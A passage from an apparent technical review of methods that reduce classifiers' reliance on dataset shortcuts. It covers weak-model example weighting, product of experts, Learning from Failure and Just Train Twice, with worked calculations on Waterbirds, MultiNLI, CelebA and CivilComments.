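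Utama and colleagues avoid the problem by using the weak model to score only examples that it did not train on. They train it on 2,000 MultiNLI pairs, which leaves about 390,000 to score. If the weak model needs more data, one can divide the training set into, say, five parts, train five weak models that each leave out a different part, and score each part with the model that did not train on it.

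Sagawa and colleagues trained a Waterbirds network until it fitted every training image, so scoring it on those images would produce an empty error set. On new images, its accuracy on the worst group was 60%. If a similar network scored the 56 waterbirds on land without having trained on them, it would probably get about 22 wrong, so the error set would still miss more than half of that group. Scoring unseen examples removes the effect of memorisation, but it does not help if the weak model has learned to recognise the birds.

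Another remedy is to keep the weak model from training on examples that are likely to conflict with the shortcut. *Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm for Combating Unknown Bias* (2023) describes a method that uses two weak models with the same structure. They train mainly on examples they predict confidently, and the method discards any example on which both are unconfident. Using one model to select confident examples was not enough, because a few conflicting examples were still selected and the model gradually memorised them.

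### Inspecting what the weak model learned

Most of the 1,000 confident errors that Sanh and colleagues read involved either a negation word or at least five shared words. The weak model predicted "contradiction" for 46% of these pairs, nearly all of which had a negation word in the hypothesis, and "entailment" for 51%, most of which had high word overlap. It predicted "neutral" for the other 3%.

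In one pair, the premise describes Jon standing in silence and the hypothesis is "Jon didn't say anything". The premise entails the hypothesis, but the weak model predicted a contradiction, apparently because of "didn't".

The results on HANS are consistent with this reading. The weak model was right on 99.8% of the pairs where the premise entails the hypothesis and on 0.4% of the others, so it answered "entailment" almost every time the words overlapped.

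Sorting errors by hand works best for shortcuts the reader already suspects. Sanh and colleagues looked for two patterns known from earlier research and acknowledge that the model may have picked up others. Anyone repeating this should also count the patterns in a random sample of the training data, because long sentences may often share five words regardless of their label.

### When the weak model is too strong

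Sanh and colleagues varied the weak model's size from 4.4 to 41.4 million parameters and trained BERT with each version in a product of experts, which adds the two models' log-probabilities during training. As the weak model grew, BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed HANS pairs rose up to a point, while its accuracy on MultiNLI fell slightly at first and then steeply.

| Weak model used to train BERT | MultiNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed |
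|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% |
| 4.4 million parameters | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% |
| 41.4 million parameters | 28% | 3% | 97% |

With the largest weak model, BERT stopped distinguishing the two kinds of pair, although the last column alone makes the result look like a great success. BERT answered "entailment" for about 3% of each kind, so its average accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing. It had replaced the rule that overlapping words mean entailment with the opposite rule.

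If the weak model learns the core feature but is overconfident, the main model can learn to predict against that feature. Suppose there are two labels, the label indicated by the core feature is right nine times out of ten, and the weak model gives that label odds of 99 to 1. Adding the two models' log-probabilities multiplies their odds. Training moves the combined odds towards the 9 to 1 that the data support, so the main model has to contribute odds of 1 to 11. Used alone, the main model gives the label indicated by the core feature a probability of about 8% and chooses the other label. If the weak model had given accurate odds of 9 to 1, the main model would have contributed even odds and learned nothing from the core feature.

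The same effect is useful when the weak model has learned only the shortcut, because its overconfidence then pushes the main model away from the shortcut. The high confidence that Utama and colleagues look for can therefore help when the weak model's accuracy is 60% to 70%, but do harm when the weak model has learned the task.

Sanh and colleagues explain the failure by the size of the gradients. A stronger weak model is confidently right about more examples, and these hardly affect the main model. It makes fewer confident errors, but the examples it gets confidently wrong produce large gradients. If there are two labels and the main model is undecided, an example has 99 times as much influence when the weak model gives the correct label a probability of 1% as when it gives it 99%. Once the weak model has learned the core feature, many of the examples it still gets wrong are likely to be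 unusual or mislabelled, which makes them a poor basis for learning the task.

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020) report the same problem in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*. Their weak models had at most half as many parameters as the main model. When they trained the weak model first and then froze it, the main model always did poorly, sometimes hardly better than guessing. They think the weak models had learned far more than the shortcut.

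Clark and colleagues trained both models together. The loss includes the error of the combined prediction and, with a weight of 0.2, the weak model's own error. This second term encourages the weak model to learn the simple patterns, leaving the complex ones to the main model. A further constraint discourages the two models from using the same information. Joint training still requires a difference in capacity. When they used identical networks for both roles, the results were often worse than with no correction, and the supposedly weak model was often at least as accurate as the main one on ordinary test data.

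Clark and colleagues also suggest using the weak model after training, to rule out answers to which it assigns an extremely low probability. The main model then chooses among the rest. In answering questions about pictures, for example, even a simple model can learn that "How many" calls for a number, which is valid knowledge that the main model may have lost.

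## Weighting examples by the weak model's confidence

The simplest way to use the weak model's predictions is to turn its probability for each example's correct label into a weight, then multiply the example's loss by that weight when training the main model.

### One minus the probability

Dagaev and colleagues set the weight of an example to the weak model's estimated chance of getting it wrong:

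$$w_i = 1 - p_{\text{weak}}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

They then divide each weight by the sum of the weights in its minibatch, the small set of examples used for one training step. If $\ell_i$ is the main model's loss on example $i$, the loss for minibatch $B$ is

$$L_B = \sum_{i \in B} \frac{w_i}{\sum_{j \in B} w_j}\,\ell_i$$

Suppose 77 of the 256 images in a minibatch contain a shortcut, and the weak model is much more confident on these than on the others.

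| Images | Number | Probability of correct label | Weight of each | Total weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With shortcut | 77 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.54 | 2.1% |
| Without shortcut | 179 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 71.60 | 97.9% |

The shortcut images make up 30% of the minibatch but now have about 2% of the influence. Each counts 0.07 times as much as in ordinary training, and each other image counts 1.4 times as much.

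Dividing by the sum keeps the training steps at their usual size. Without it, the average weight in this minibatch would be 0.29, which would act much like cutting the learning rate by more than two thirds. But the division causes a problem when conflicting examples are very rare, because the aligned examples get all the weight in any minibatch without conflicting ones. If conflicting examples make up 0.5% of the training set, about 28% of minibatches of 256 contain none. Dividing by the average weight over the whole training set would avoid this problem.

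### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Dagaev and colleagues tested the rule on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They treated each of the 45 possible pairs of classes as a separate task, with 9,000 training and 1,000 validation images, and added one of two artificial shortcuts to 30% of the images in each class:

- The local shortcut was a line of three pixels in the upper left corner, red for one class and blue for the other. It imitates a marker in the corner of an X-ray.
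- The global shortcut was a faint pattern of noise over the whole image, with a different pattern for each class. It imitates a slight distortion in a camera lens.

The weak model had one convolutional layer with four channels, followed by a classification layer. It had no nonlinear step between the two, so its score for each class was a linear function of the pixels. The main model was a much deeper image network, either ResNet-56 or VGG-11. The researchers trained the weak model for 40 epochs and the main model for 150, and averaged the results for each pair over 10 runs.

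They tested each main model on three versions of the same test photographs. Every photograph had its own class's shortcut in the aligned version, the other class's shortcut in the conflicting version, and no shortcut in the neutral version.

After ordinary training, accuracy was very high on aligned images and low on conflicting ones. When training examples were weighted by the weak model's confidence, accuracy was similarly high on all three versions, though slightly lower on aligned images than after ordinary training. The pattern was the same for both shortcuts and both main models, although ResNet-56 seemed more susceptible to shortcuts. Dagaev and colleagues suggest this might be because of its skip connections, which carry information past some of its layers.

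No training image carried the wrong class's shortcut, so the main model had no conflicting examples to learn from. It learned instead from the 70% of images without the shortcut, which serve a similar purpose because the shortcut cannot lower the loss on them. Waterbirds is harder because every image has a background and only 5% of the backgrounds point to the wrong label.

### Why the weights have to come from a weak model

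As a control, Dagaev and colleagues computed the weights with a network of the same architecture as the main model. They then fitted a logistic regression to each set of weights to measure how well the weight alone predicted whether an image contained a shortcut.

| Source of the weights | Local shortcut | Global shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 91.5% | 90.4% |
| Full-size network | 70.0% | 70.0% |

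Since 70% of the images had no shortcut, answering "no shortcut" every time would also score 70%. The full-size network's weights therefore gave practically no information about which images had the shortcut. This is probably because the network had learned to classify nearly all its training images, with or without the shortcut, so almost every weight was close to zero. In the journal version of their paper (2023), Dagaev and colleagues add that the two sets of weights were only moderately correlated for most pairs of classes.

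Main models trained with example weights from the full-size network did better on conflicting images than ordinarily trained models, but much worse than models trained with weights from the weak model. On neutral and aligned images, they did worse than both. When nearly all weights are tiny, normalising them magnifies small differences, so a few unusual images may have dominated the training.

To measure how the benefit shrinks on easy pairs of classes, Dagaev and colleagues combined the change in accuracy on conflicting images with the change on neutral ones:

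$$\text{benefit} = \left[\operatorname{logit}(a^{\text{conflicting}}_{\text{weighted}}) - \operatorname{logit}(a^{\text{conflicting}}_{\text{ordinary}})\right] + \left[\operatorname{logit}(a^{\text{neutral}}_{\text{weighted}}) - \operatorname{logit}(a^{\text{neutral}}_{\text{ordinary}})\right]$$

Here $a$ is an accuracy and $\operatorname{logit}(a) = \log\frac{a}{1-a}$. For example, raising accuracy on conflicting images from 50% to 80% adds 1.39, and lowering accuracy on neutral images from 95% to 94% subtracts 0.19. The benefit was almost always positive when the weights came from the weak model, and often negative when they came from the full-size network. The benefit tended to be smaller when an ordinarily trained network was more accurate on neutral images.

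If the weak model has learned what frogs look like, as Dagaev and colleagues suspect, it might give a typical frog a probability of 0.95 and an odd-looking one 0.30. The odd one then gets 14 times the weight, although neither contains a shortcut. Typical frogs then contribute little to the main model's training. The correlation could also arise because ordinary training relies less on the shortcut when the classes are easy to distinguish, which would leave less for the weighting to improve.

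### Learning from Failure

Nam and colleagues compute the weights while both models are still learning. Their weak model has the same architecture as the main model. What makes it weak is generalised cross-entropy, the loss that favours examples a network already predicts well. Each training step of Learning from Failure has four parts:

1. Draw a minibatch.
2. Update the weak model using generalised cross-entropy.
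3. Give each example a weight based on the two models' current losses.
4. Update the main model using ordinary cross-entropy multiplied by these weights.

They call the weight the relative difficulty score:

$$W(x) = \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{weak}}(x)}{\text{CE}_{\text{weak}}(x) + \text{CE}_{\text{main}}(x)}$$

where $\text{CE}$ is the cross-entropy, $-\log p$, of the model's probability for the correct label. Both networks start out untrained, so every weight is initially close to one half. The table compares this formula with Dagaev and colleagues' weight before any normalisation.

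| Example | Weak model's $p$ | Main model's $p$ | $1-p_{\text{weak}}$ | Relative difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, main model unsure | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Aligned, main model sure | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Conflicting, main model unsure | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Conflicting, main model sure | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Wrong for both models | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

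The weight of an aligned example returns to one half once both models have learned it, but by then its loss is too small to affect training much. The last row matters more in practice. A mislabelled example that neither model can predict gets almost full weight under the simpler rule and half weight under relative difficulty.

Nam and colleagues smooth the losses with a moving average, using a decay of 0.7, because the raw scores made training less stable. They took $q = 0.7$ for generalised cross-entropy from Zhang and Sabuncu without tuning it.

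When 99.5% of the training examples in Colored MNIST are aligned, only about 300 of the 60,000 images conflict with the color shortcut. Learning from Failure raised accuracy on balanced test data from 35.3% to 63.4%. Group DRO, which uses group labels, reached 59.7% on the same data.

This improvement comes with lower accuracy on aligned data. In Nam and colleagues' training curves for Colored MNIST, an ordinary network reached 100% on aligned examples, while their main model reached about 80% on both aligned and conflicting examples. If future data resembled the training data, the ordinary network would be the better choice.

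On CelebA, a dataset of photographs of people, the method raised accuracy in predicting hair colour from 70.3% to 84.2%, averaged equally over the four groups. This was close to group DRO's 85.4%. When the label was heavy makeup, accuracy rose only from 62.0% to 66.2%.

For a more realistic test, Nam and colleagues collected photographs of six actions, such as climbing and fishing. The 1,941 training images show each action in its typical place, and the 654 test images show it elsewhere. Average accuracy rose from 51.9% to 63.0%. The training set was designed to contain no conflicting examples, so the improvement probably came from training photographs in which the place was less obvious. The test set is small, with only 42 pictures of fishing, so results for single actions are uncertain.

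The weighting formula contributes a lot to these results. Nam and colleagues tried replacing it with the combination rule from RUBi, an earlier method that uses the weak model's predictions to mask the main model's. With that rule, accuracy on the hardest version of Colored MNIST was 36.4%, barely above ordinary training. They conclude that reweighting generally works better than altering predictions, though this comparison covers only one rule on one dataset.

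### Training the models together or in turn

Joint training removes the need to choose a small network or a stopping time for the weak model. The weights also adapt as the main model improves. But the weak model has to keep relying on the shortcut until the end of training. The weights also carry little information early in training, when a network is most likely to pick up a shortcut.

Two-stage training fixes the example weights before the main model starts training, so a practitioner can inspect them and discard a bad weak model first. It can also take much less compute. Dagaev and colleagues train only one small layer in addition to the main model, whereas Learning from Failure updates two full-size networks at every step. Their experiments do not include Learning from Failure, so they don't show which schedule gives better accuracy.

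The weight formula does not require training the weak and main models together. *Diffusing DeBias* (2025) keeps the relative difficulty score but replaces Nam and colleagues' weak model with a frozen one, so the weights change during training only as the main model's loss changes.

### How this differs from focusing on hard examples

Researchers were already giving difficult examples more weight for other purposes. Hard-example mining selects the examples on which the network currently does worst. Focal loss, introduced in 2017 for detecting objects in images, does something similar with a smooth formula:

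$$\text{FL} = (1-p)^{\gamma}\,(-\log p)$$

Here $p$ is the network's own probability for the correct label, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the loss is weighted towards hard examples. With $\gamma = 1$, the multiplier has the same form as Dagaev and colleagues' weight, but the probability comes from the network being trained. Their weight comes from a separate, simpler network because they want to know whether an example "can be mastered through simple means", not how difficult it is in general.

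Early in training, the two approaches can favour the same examples. A main model that has just learned to use backgrounds misclassifies the waterbirds on land, so focal loss gives them a high weight too. Once the main model has memorised those 56 pictures, focal loss reduces their weight to almost nothing, while a fixed weak model that still gets them wrong keeps their weight high. Focal loss also favours examples that are hard for reasons unrelated to the shortcut, such as a blurred landbird in a forest, which a weak model that relies on the background classifies easily.

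Learning from Failure lowers an example's relative difficulty score when the main model's loss on it is higher, whereas focal loss raises the example's multiplier.

Dagaev and colleagues describe their control with a full-size network as a counterpart to methods that emphasise challenging examples. The match is imperfect because those methods update the example weights throughout training, whereas the control used fixed example weights from a trained network.

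### Changing the weight formula

Vandenhirtz, Manduchi and colleagues (2023), in *Signal Is Harder to Learn than Bias*, borrowed the form of focal loss but put the weak model's probability into it:

$$w = (1-p_{\text{weak}})^q, \qquad 0 < q \le 1$$

At $q = 1$ this is Dagaev and colleagues' rule. Vandenhirtz and colleagues used $q = 0.7$, which reduces the weight of shortcut images less. In the minibatch of 256 above, those images would keep 5% of the weight instead of 2%. Vandenhirtz and colleagues train both models together, as Nam and colleagues do, and argue that with their simpler formula there is no need to use the moving average or to divide each loss by the largest in its class.

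Their system also shows users which features the weak model relies on, using a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs each image. They ran the same system with each weight formula to separate the formula's effect from the autoencoder's. The table gives accuracy on balanced test data from Colored MNIST.

| Conflicting share of training set | ERM | Learning from Failure | New system, relative difficulty | New system, $(1-p_{\text{weak}})^{0.7}$ |
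|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.9% | 70.2% | 80.2% | 85.2% |
| 10% | 91.2% | 82.0% | 86.1% | 85.4% |
| 5% | 85.5% | 81.2% | 84.1% | 86.1% |
| 2% | 73.3% | 77.0% | 79.4% | 83.8% |
| 1% | 59.4% | 68.9% | 74.2% | 80.0% |
| 0.5% | 43.7% | 60.4% | 64.2% | 71.6% |

The simpler formula did better at every level except 10%, and at all six levels on Corrupted CIFAR-10, so it seems a reasonable default when the weak model is sufficiently biased. But the full system did not always beat Learning from Failure. With 1% conflicting examples on Corrupted CIFAR-10, it scored 35.2%, compared with 39.4% for Learning from Failure. Vandenhirtz and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoder makes the system more interpretable but somewhat less accurate.

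The top rows show the risk of using these methods by default. When the colour shortcut gave the wrong digit for a fifth of the training images, Learning from Failure scored almost 25 points lower than ordinary training. Vandenhirtz and colleagues think the shortcut was probably no longer easier to learn than the digit then. Their figures for Learning from Failure differ from those of Nam and colleagues partly because they also generated a new version of the dataset for each run.

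Another recent formula is less selective. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses a hypothesis-only weak model on SNLI and sets

$$w_i = \frac{1}{c_i^{\lambda} + \epsilon}$$

where $c_i$ is the weak model's confidence, $\lambda$ controls the strength of the effect, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Despite the title, this is example weighting rather than a product of experts.

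With $\lambda = 1$, an example at confidence 0.98 gets about 60% of the weight of one at 0.60, compared with 5% under Dagaev and colleagues' rule. The formula also does not include the correct label. If $c_i$ is the weak model's confidence in its predicted label, examples it gets confidently wrong also lose weight, even though they are the most useful for reducing reliance on the shortcut. Computing the weight from the probability of the correct label avoids this.

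### Scoring the shortcut and the core feature separately

A single weight cannot show whether an aligned image has an easy or a difficult core feature. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) give each example two scores and use them to choose a small training set. In effect, every example outside that set gets a weight of zero. Their procedure has four steps:

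1. Train a weak model for a tenth of the usual number of epochs. After each epoch, give every example the weight $\exp(-\ell_i/m)$, where $\ell_i$ is its loss and $m$ is the median loss. An example with no loss gets a weight of 1, and one with three times the median loss gets 0.05, so the model concentrates on what it already finds easy.
2. Freeze the weak model and train a second network on what its predictions leave unexplained.
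3. Average each network's loss on every example over its epochs. The weak model's average measures how hard the shortcut is, and the second network's average measures how hard the core feature is.
4. Use the weak model's losses to divide the examples into two clusters. Fill the new training set from the high-loss cluster first, then add examples from the other cluster according to their core-feature scores.

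For larger training sets, the last step takes the low-loss examples with the easiest core features, because aligned examples with difficult core features encourage the network to rely on the shortcut. For training sets below 40% of the original size, it usually samples evenly across levels of core-feature difficulty to preserve variety.

A tenth of Waterbirds is about 480 images. If the clustering were perfect, the new set would contain all 240 conflicting images and about 240 aligned ones. If the aligned images had the usual proportions of landbirds and waterbirds, each kind of bird would appear equally often on land and water.

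Fazla and Hashemi then trained an ordinary network on the selected images, using weights to balance the classes. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, a version of Colored MNIST, MetaShift (cats and dogs indoors or outdoors), and UrbanCars-B (city and country cars on city or country backgrounds).

| Training data | Waterbirds | Colored MNIST | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
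| All examples | 81.2% | 56.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Random 10% | 62.2% | 1.8% | 66.0% | 51.1% |
| Hardest 10%, single score | 88.1% | 52.7% | 35.2% | 28.5% |
| 10% chosen with group labels | 92.7% | 71.7% | 70.1% | 84.0% |
| 10% chosen with two scores | 91.9% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 84.3% |

The single score is based on an ordinary network's errors early in training. On Waterbirds, it works almost as well as the two scores, but it works far worse on the other datasets, which supports separating the two kinds of difficulty. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.0% to 92.8% with the selected images.

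Selecting too many conflicting examples can lower worst-group accuracy. A tenth of MetaShift is 180 images, fewer than the 300 that conflict with the shortcut. Selection with group labels takes conflicting images first, so all 180 conflict, which reverses the shortcut. Training on them gave lower worst-group accuracy than training on all the examples. Perfect clustering would create the same problem for the two-score method, so a larger set is better when conflicting examples are relatively common.

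Fazla and Hashemi train the final network on 10% of the data but increase the number of epochs tenfold to keep the number of updates constant, so using less data doesn't reduce the computation proportionally. On Waterbirds, the final network trains for 3,000 epochs on the selected images. The two scoring networks require additional computation, although other projects can reuse the selected images. The method needs no group labels for training or validation, but its training settings come from earlier studies, which may have used group labels to choose them.

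## Upweighting the weak model's errors: Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice uses two weights instead of a continuous range. Every example that the weak model misclassifies gets the same large weight, and every other example gets a weight of 1. On a task with two labels, an image whose correct label has a probability of 0.49 under the weak model therefore counts as much as one at 0.01, and far more than one at 0.51.

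### The algorithm

Liu and colleagues train the two models in four steps:

1. Train a network by ERM for $T$ epochs. This is the weak model.
2. Run it over the training set and collect every example it misclassifies. These examples form the error set $E$.
3. Build a larger training set that contains each example in $E$ $\lambda$ times and every other example once.
4. Train a fresh network on this larger set by ERM. This is the main model.

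Apart from a constant factor, the main model minimises

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta), \qquad w_i = \begin{cases}\lambda & \text{if example } i \text{ is in } E\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives ordinary training (ERM), so Liu and colleagues expect the method to do at least as well as ERM if the validation set is large enough to choose $\lambda$ well.

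For both models, Liu and colleagues used a pretrained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the two image datasets and a pretrained BERT on the two text datasets. They chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) reports that the method rarely improves on ERM without those labels.

| Dataset | Epochs for the weak model, $T$ | Copies of each error, $\lambda$ |
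|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60 | 100 |
| CelebA | 1 | 50 |
| MultiNLI | 2 | 6 |
| CivilComments | 2 | 6 |

The value of $T$ is meaningful only together with the other training settings. Sixty epochs can still be early stopping on Waterbirds because the dataset is small. They amount to about 288,000 image presentations, less than twice as many as one epoch of CelebA. The weak model also learned slowly. Its learning rate was a hundredth of the one Liu and colleagues chose for ERM, and its penalty on large parameter values was 10,000 times as strong. At the higher learning rate and with the usual penalty, Sagawa and colleagues needed only one epoch to get a network that relied almost entirely on the background.

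On the text datasets, the chosen values were the largest that Liu and colleagues tried, so higher ones might have worked better. They also found that using different optimisers for the two models helped. They trained the weak model with plain stochastic gradient descent and the main model with AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter.

Copying the errors makes training slower. By the counts below, an epoch on the enlarged Waterbirds set takes about 6.3 times as many steps as one on the original. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that Just Train Twice took 1.9 times as long as ERM across four datasets. Multiplying the loss by $\lambda$ avoids the extra copies, but training can become unstable with either approach. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) compared ways of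 balancing groups and found that upsampling and upweighting both caused large drops in worst-group accuracy during training on CelebA and CivilComments. The main model therefore needs a well-chosen stopping point too.

### Results on four datasets

Each cell gives worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy, as Liu and colleagues reported them.

| Dataset | ERM | Learning from Failure | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
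|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% / 97.3% | 78.0% / 91.2% | 86.7% / 93.3% | 91.4% / 93.5% |
| CelebA | 47.2% / 95.6% | 77.2% / 85.1% | 81.1% / 88.0% | 88.9% / 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% / 82.4% | 70.2% / 80.8% | 72.6% / 78.6% | 77.7% / 81.4% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% / 92.6% | 58.8% / 92.5% | 69.3% / 91.1% | 69.9% / 88.9% |

Just Train Twice had better worst-group accuracy than Learning from Failure on every dataset. It closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO on Waterbirds, 81% on CelebA, 48% on MultiNLI and 95% on CivilComments. The average is 75%, as Liu and colleagues claim. Their abstract on the conference website has 85% and their slides have 73%, but only 75% matches the results above.

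The CivilComments share probably overstates how well Just Train Twice does. Group DRO cannot handle the 16 overlapping groups used for evaluation, so Liu and colleagues trained it on four broader groups, defined by the label and whether a comment mentions any identity. Group DRO might have done better with groups closer to those in the test.

Just Train Twice lowered average accuracy compared with ERM, by a mean of 4.2 points across datasets and by 7.6 points on CelebA. Group DRO had higher average and worst-group accuracy than Just Train Twice on CelebA, so the lower average there is partly due to not having group labels. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) reports a similar gap in worst-group accuracy on MIMIC-IV, a dataset of hospital records, with 71.9% for Just Train Twice and 76.2% for group DRO. Their average accuracies were nearly equal.

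*Just Mix Once*, a 2021 workshop paper by Giannone, Havrylov and colleagues, breaks down the Waterbirds result by group. After Just Train Twice, accuracy was 87.5% on waterbirds on land and 86.7% on landbirds on water, which had become the worst group. Accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 99.3% to 94.3%. The average weights each group by its share of the training set, and landbirds on land make up 73% of that set, so they account for most of the four-point drop in average accuracy.

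### The Waterbirds error set

Liu and colleagues report each group's enrichment in the error set, which is its share of the error set divided by its share of the training set. The number of error-set images from each group can be calculated from the enrichments and the group counts.

The error set contains 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%). These make up 19.1% of the error set, so its size is $49 / 0.191 \approx 257$ images. Landbirds on water are 3.8% of the training set and have an enrichment of 6.97, so they make up about 26.5% of the error set, or 68 images. The same calculation gives 136 waterbirds on water (enrichment 2.40) and 4 landbirds on land (0.02). The four counts add up to 257, although rounding in the published figures could shift one of them slightly.

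With $\lambda = 100$, each of these images appears 100 times, so the waterbirds-on-land group has $49 \times 100 + 7 = 4{,}907$ images. The last four columns of the table contain calculated values, not published results.

| Group | Training images | In error set | After upsampling | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 3,894 | 73.0% | 12.9% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 | 14,521 | 22.0% | 48.0% |
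| Landbirds on water | 184 | 68 | 6,916 | 3.8% | 22.9% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 4,907 | 1.2% | 16.2% |
| Total | 4,795 | 257 | 30,238 | 100% | 100% |

Upsampling reduces the share of aligned examples from 95% to 61% and makes the background a poor predictor of the label. In the original training set, 85% of the images with a water background show waterbirds, compared with 1.6% of those with a land background. After upsampling, the figures are 68% and 56%, so a classifier using only the background could do no better than answer "waterbird" every time.

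The error set achieves this even though it is far from the ideal set of all 240 conflicting images. It contains 117 of them, along with 140 aligned images. Giannone and colleagues found a similar mix after training a weak model for 60 epochs. Their error set had 110 conflicting images, barely more than the 107 after 20 epochs, but the number of aligned images had fallen from 290 to 128.

The 257 errors are 5% of the original images but make up 85% of the upsampled set, so the main model's training mix depends mostly on which images the weak model got wrong. Raising $\lambda$ further would change little, because waterbirds on land are 19.1% of the error set and their share of the upsampled set could never exceed that.

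### Label rebalancing

Upsampling also raises the share of waterbirds from 23% to 64%, because 185 of the 257 errors are waterbirds. Most of these are on water, where the shortcut gives the correct label. Liu and colleagues suggest that the weak model gets them wrong because waterbirds are the rarer label. A network with low confidence about an image tends to predict the more common label. In their slides, they add that the water is hard to make out in the misclassified images.

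To test whether these aligned images matter, Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, and worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. When they instead replaced every image in the full error set with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell only to 86%. The number of images from each group evidently matters more than which images they are, so the faint water cannot explain much of the benefit.

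The drop to 80.7% may not be due to the labels alone. If $\lambda$ stayed at 100, removing the waterbirds on water would leave landbirds in 87% of the images with a water background, partly reversing the shortcut. Another experiment separates the two effects better by replacing only the aligned images in the error set with randomly chosen aligned images, most of which would be landbirds on land. By arithmetic, waterbirds would then make up about 30% of the upsampled data instead of 64%. The background would remain about as uninformative as before, with waterbirds in 38% of water images and 26% of land images. Worst-group accuracy still fell substantially, which suggests that the label balance matters.

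Upsampling exactly the images that conflict with the shortcut works less well than upsampling the weak model's actual errors, for a related reason. When Liu and colleagues used group labels to upsample only the conflicting images, worst-group accuracy was 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, compared with 86.7% and 81.1% for Just Train Twice. In CelebA, 71,629 of the 73,016 conflicting photographs show women who are not blond, according to the group counts from Idrissi and colleagues, so upsampling all of them makes the blond label even rarer. Upsampling the actual errors makes that label more common, because the share of blond people works out to about 86% of the error set, compared with only 15% of the training set. Most of the blond people in the error set are women, for whom the shortcut gives the right label.

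The clearest case is CivilComments, where the enrichment of toxic comments is between 8.48 and 8.58 for all eight identities, and that of non-toxic comments is never above 0.09. Since toxic comments make up 11.3% of the training set, a set containing only toxic comments would have an enrichment of about 8.8. The weak model had apparently learned to label almost every comment "non-toxic", so its error set is nearly the same as the set of toxic comments. Upsampling the error set sixfold raises the share of toxic comments from 11% to a little over 40%, but barely changes how often they mention one identity rather than another. Giving the rarer label more weight could achieve the same effect without training a weak model.

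The labels in MultiNLI are equally common, so there is no label imbalance to correct, and Just Train Twice gained least there, at 4.7 points. The error set is also much less selective. The weak model gets nearly 30% of all training pairs wrong, and the worst group, neutral pairs with a negation word, is only 2.2 times as common among those errors as in the training set. Upsampling therefore raises this group's share from 1.0% to only about 1.7%. The small gain could reflect either the balanced labels or the poor error set.

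When Idrissi and colleagues reran the four benchmarks, sampling each label equally often gave an average worst-group accuracy of 76.2%, compared with 74.1% for Just Train Twice. On datasets with unequal label counts, practitioners should therefore try label balancing first, and count the examples of each label in the error set before attributing an improvement to reduced reliance on the shortcut.

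### Mislabelled examples in the error set

Mislabelled examples also end up in the error set, and Just Train Twice then copies each of them $\lambda$ times. Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022), in *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, found such examples in MultiNLI and in FEVER, a dataset for checking claims against written evidence. One FEVER claim is that the song "Nice & Slow" came out in 1968. The evidence describes it as a single from 1998, so the network was right to predict "refutes", but the example is labelled "supports".

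Chen and colleagues remove suspicious examples from the error set before upsampling it. They represent each example by the output $h$ of the network's second-to-last layer and measure its distance from the mean $\mu_y$ of its labelled class:

$$M(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu_y)^\top \Sigma_y^{-1}(h-\mu_y)}$$

Here $\Sigma_y$ is the class's covariance matrix, so distance counts for less in directions where the class varies a lot. Examples unusually far from the mean no longer get extra weight. The table gives averages over five runs.

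| Method | FEVER, worst group | FEVER, average | MultiNLI, worst group | MultiNLI, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 48.6% | 87.8% | 72.0% | 84.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 50.5% | 86.8% | 75.5% | 83.0% |
| Just Train Twice, outliers removed | 50.2% | 87.4% | 77.3% | 83.0% |

Removing outliers improved worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI and average accuracy on FEVER. Chen and colleagues read random samples of 100 outliers and 100 other examples from each dataset. In FEVER, 24 of the outliers and 1 of the other examples had wrong labels, compared with 10 and 4 in MultiNLI. Most outliers had correct labels, so the filter may also discard rare but useful examples. Few of the outliers came from MultiNLI's worst group, so removing them must have helped that group indirectly. Chen and colleagues suggest that the outliers had distorted the boundaries between classes.

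Correctly labelled aligned examples seem to do less harm in the error set. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) used a different method to detect conflicting images in Waterbirds and flagged about twice as many images as were actually conflicting. Rebalancing the data with these flags still raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%. This result comes from a single run on one dataset, but it agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that an error set can work well when more than half of it is aligned.

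### Fixed and changing error sets

Distributionally robust optimisation of the conditional value at risk (CVaR DRO) also focuses on high-loss examples without using group labels, but it selects them again at every training step. It minimises the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of training examples with the highest losses:

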